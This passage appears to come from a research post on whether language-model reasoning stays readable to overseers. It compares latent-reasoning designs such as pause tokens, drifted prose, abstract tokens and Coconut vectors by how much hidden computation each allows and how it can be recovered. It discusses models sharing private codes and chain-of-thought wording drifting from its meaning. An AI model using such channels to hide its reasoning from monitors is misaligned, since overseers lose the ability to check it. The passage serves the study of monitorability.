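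Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma drafts a stretch of text, revises it repeatedly, and passes hidden vectors along with each draft. According to Sheffield and colleagues, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that they can often tell what those vectors encode. The Redwood group values this work but doubts that such methods can fully replace a readable chain of thought, and predicts that the methods will work less well on larger models.

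Natural language autoencoders are a more general tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2026) retrain a copy of a model to describe the original's hidden states in words. A second network then tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description, which tests how much the description captured. The two networks could come to share a private code, so a good reconstruction doesn't prove that the words have their ordinary meaning. The wording of a chain of thought can drift from its ordinary meaning in the same way.

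### Where each kind of token stands

The table compares emitted tokens with the latent designs. "Pass" means the depth of one forward pass, and the capacities are upper limits on what one step can return to the first layer. The capacities for words and vectors are based on the example model, which has a vocabulary of 129,000 tokens and vectors of 7,000 numbers.

| Kind | Opaque depth | Capacity per step | What a reader gets | Means of recovery |
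|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots and pause tokens | One pass, plus a little | None | Nothing | Logit lens on hidden states, tested on numbers and names |
| Shortened reasoning | One pass | 17 bits | Ordinary words with gaps | Working out the missing steps, at the risk of inventing them |
| Drifted prose | One pass if the words still count as readable, otherwise one per token | 17 bits | Some of the meaning | Comparing many transcripts; paraphrasing or editing passages |
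| Codes that stand for text | One pass per code by the Redwood tests | 10 bits | Nothing without a decoder | The decoder, unless later training changes how the model uses the codes |
| Abstract tokens | One pass per token | 6 bits | Nothing | Swapping or shuffling tokens to test their effect; no published translation |
| Looped model | One pass, multiplied by the loops | 17 bits between tokens, a full vector between loops | Ordinary text | Reading the text; probing hidden states |
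| Full-bandwidth transformer | One pass per token | 17 bits and a vector of 112,000 | Ordinary text that may be incomplete | Reading the text; translating vectors |
| Coconut | One pass per vector | 112,000 bits | Nothing | Translating vectors |

Abstract tokens allow as many hidden steps as Coconut, but each step can feed only a tiny fraction as much information back into the model. An investigator can replace one abstract token with each of the other 63 and see how the answer changes, but cannot try every possible change to a vector of 7,000 numbers.
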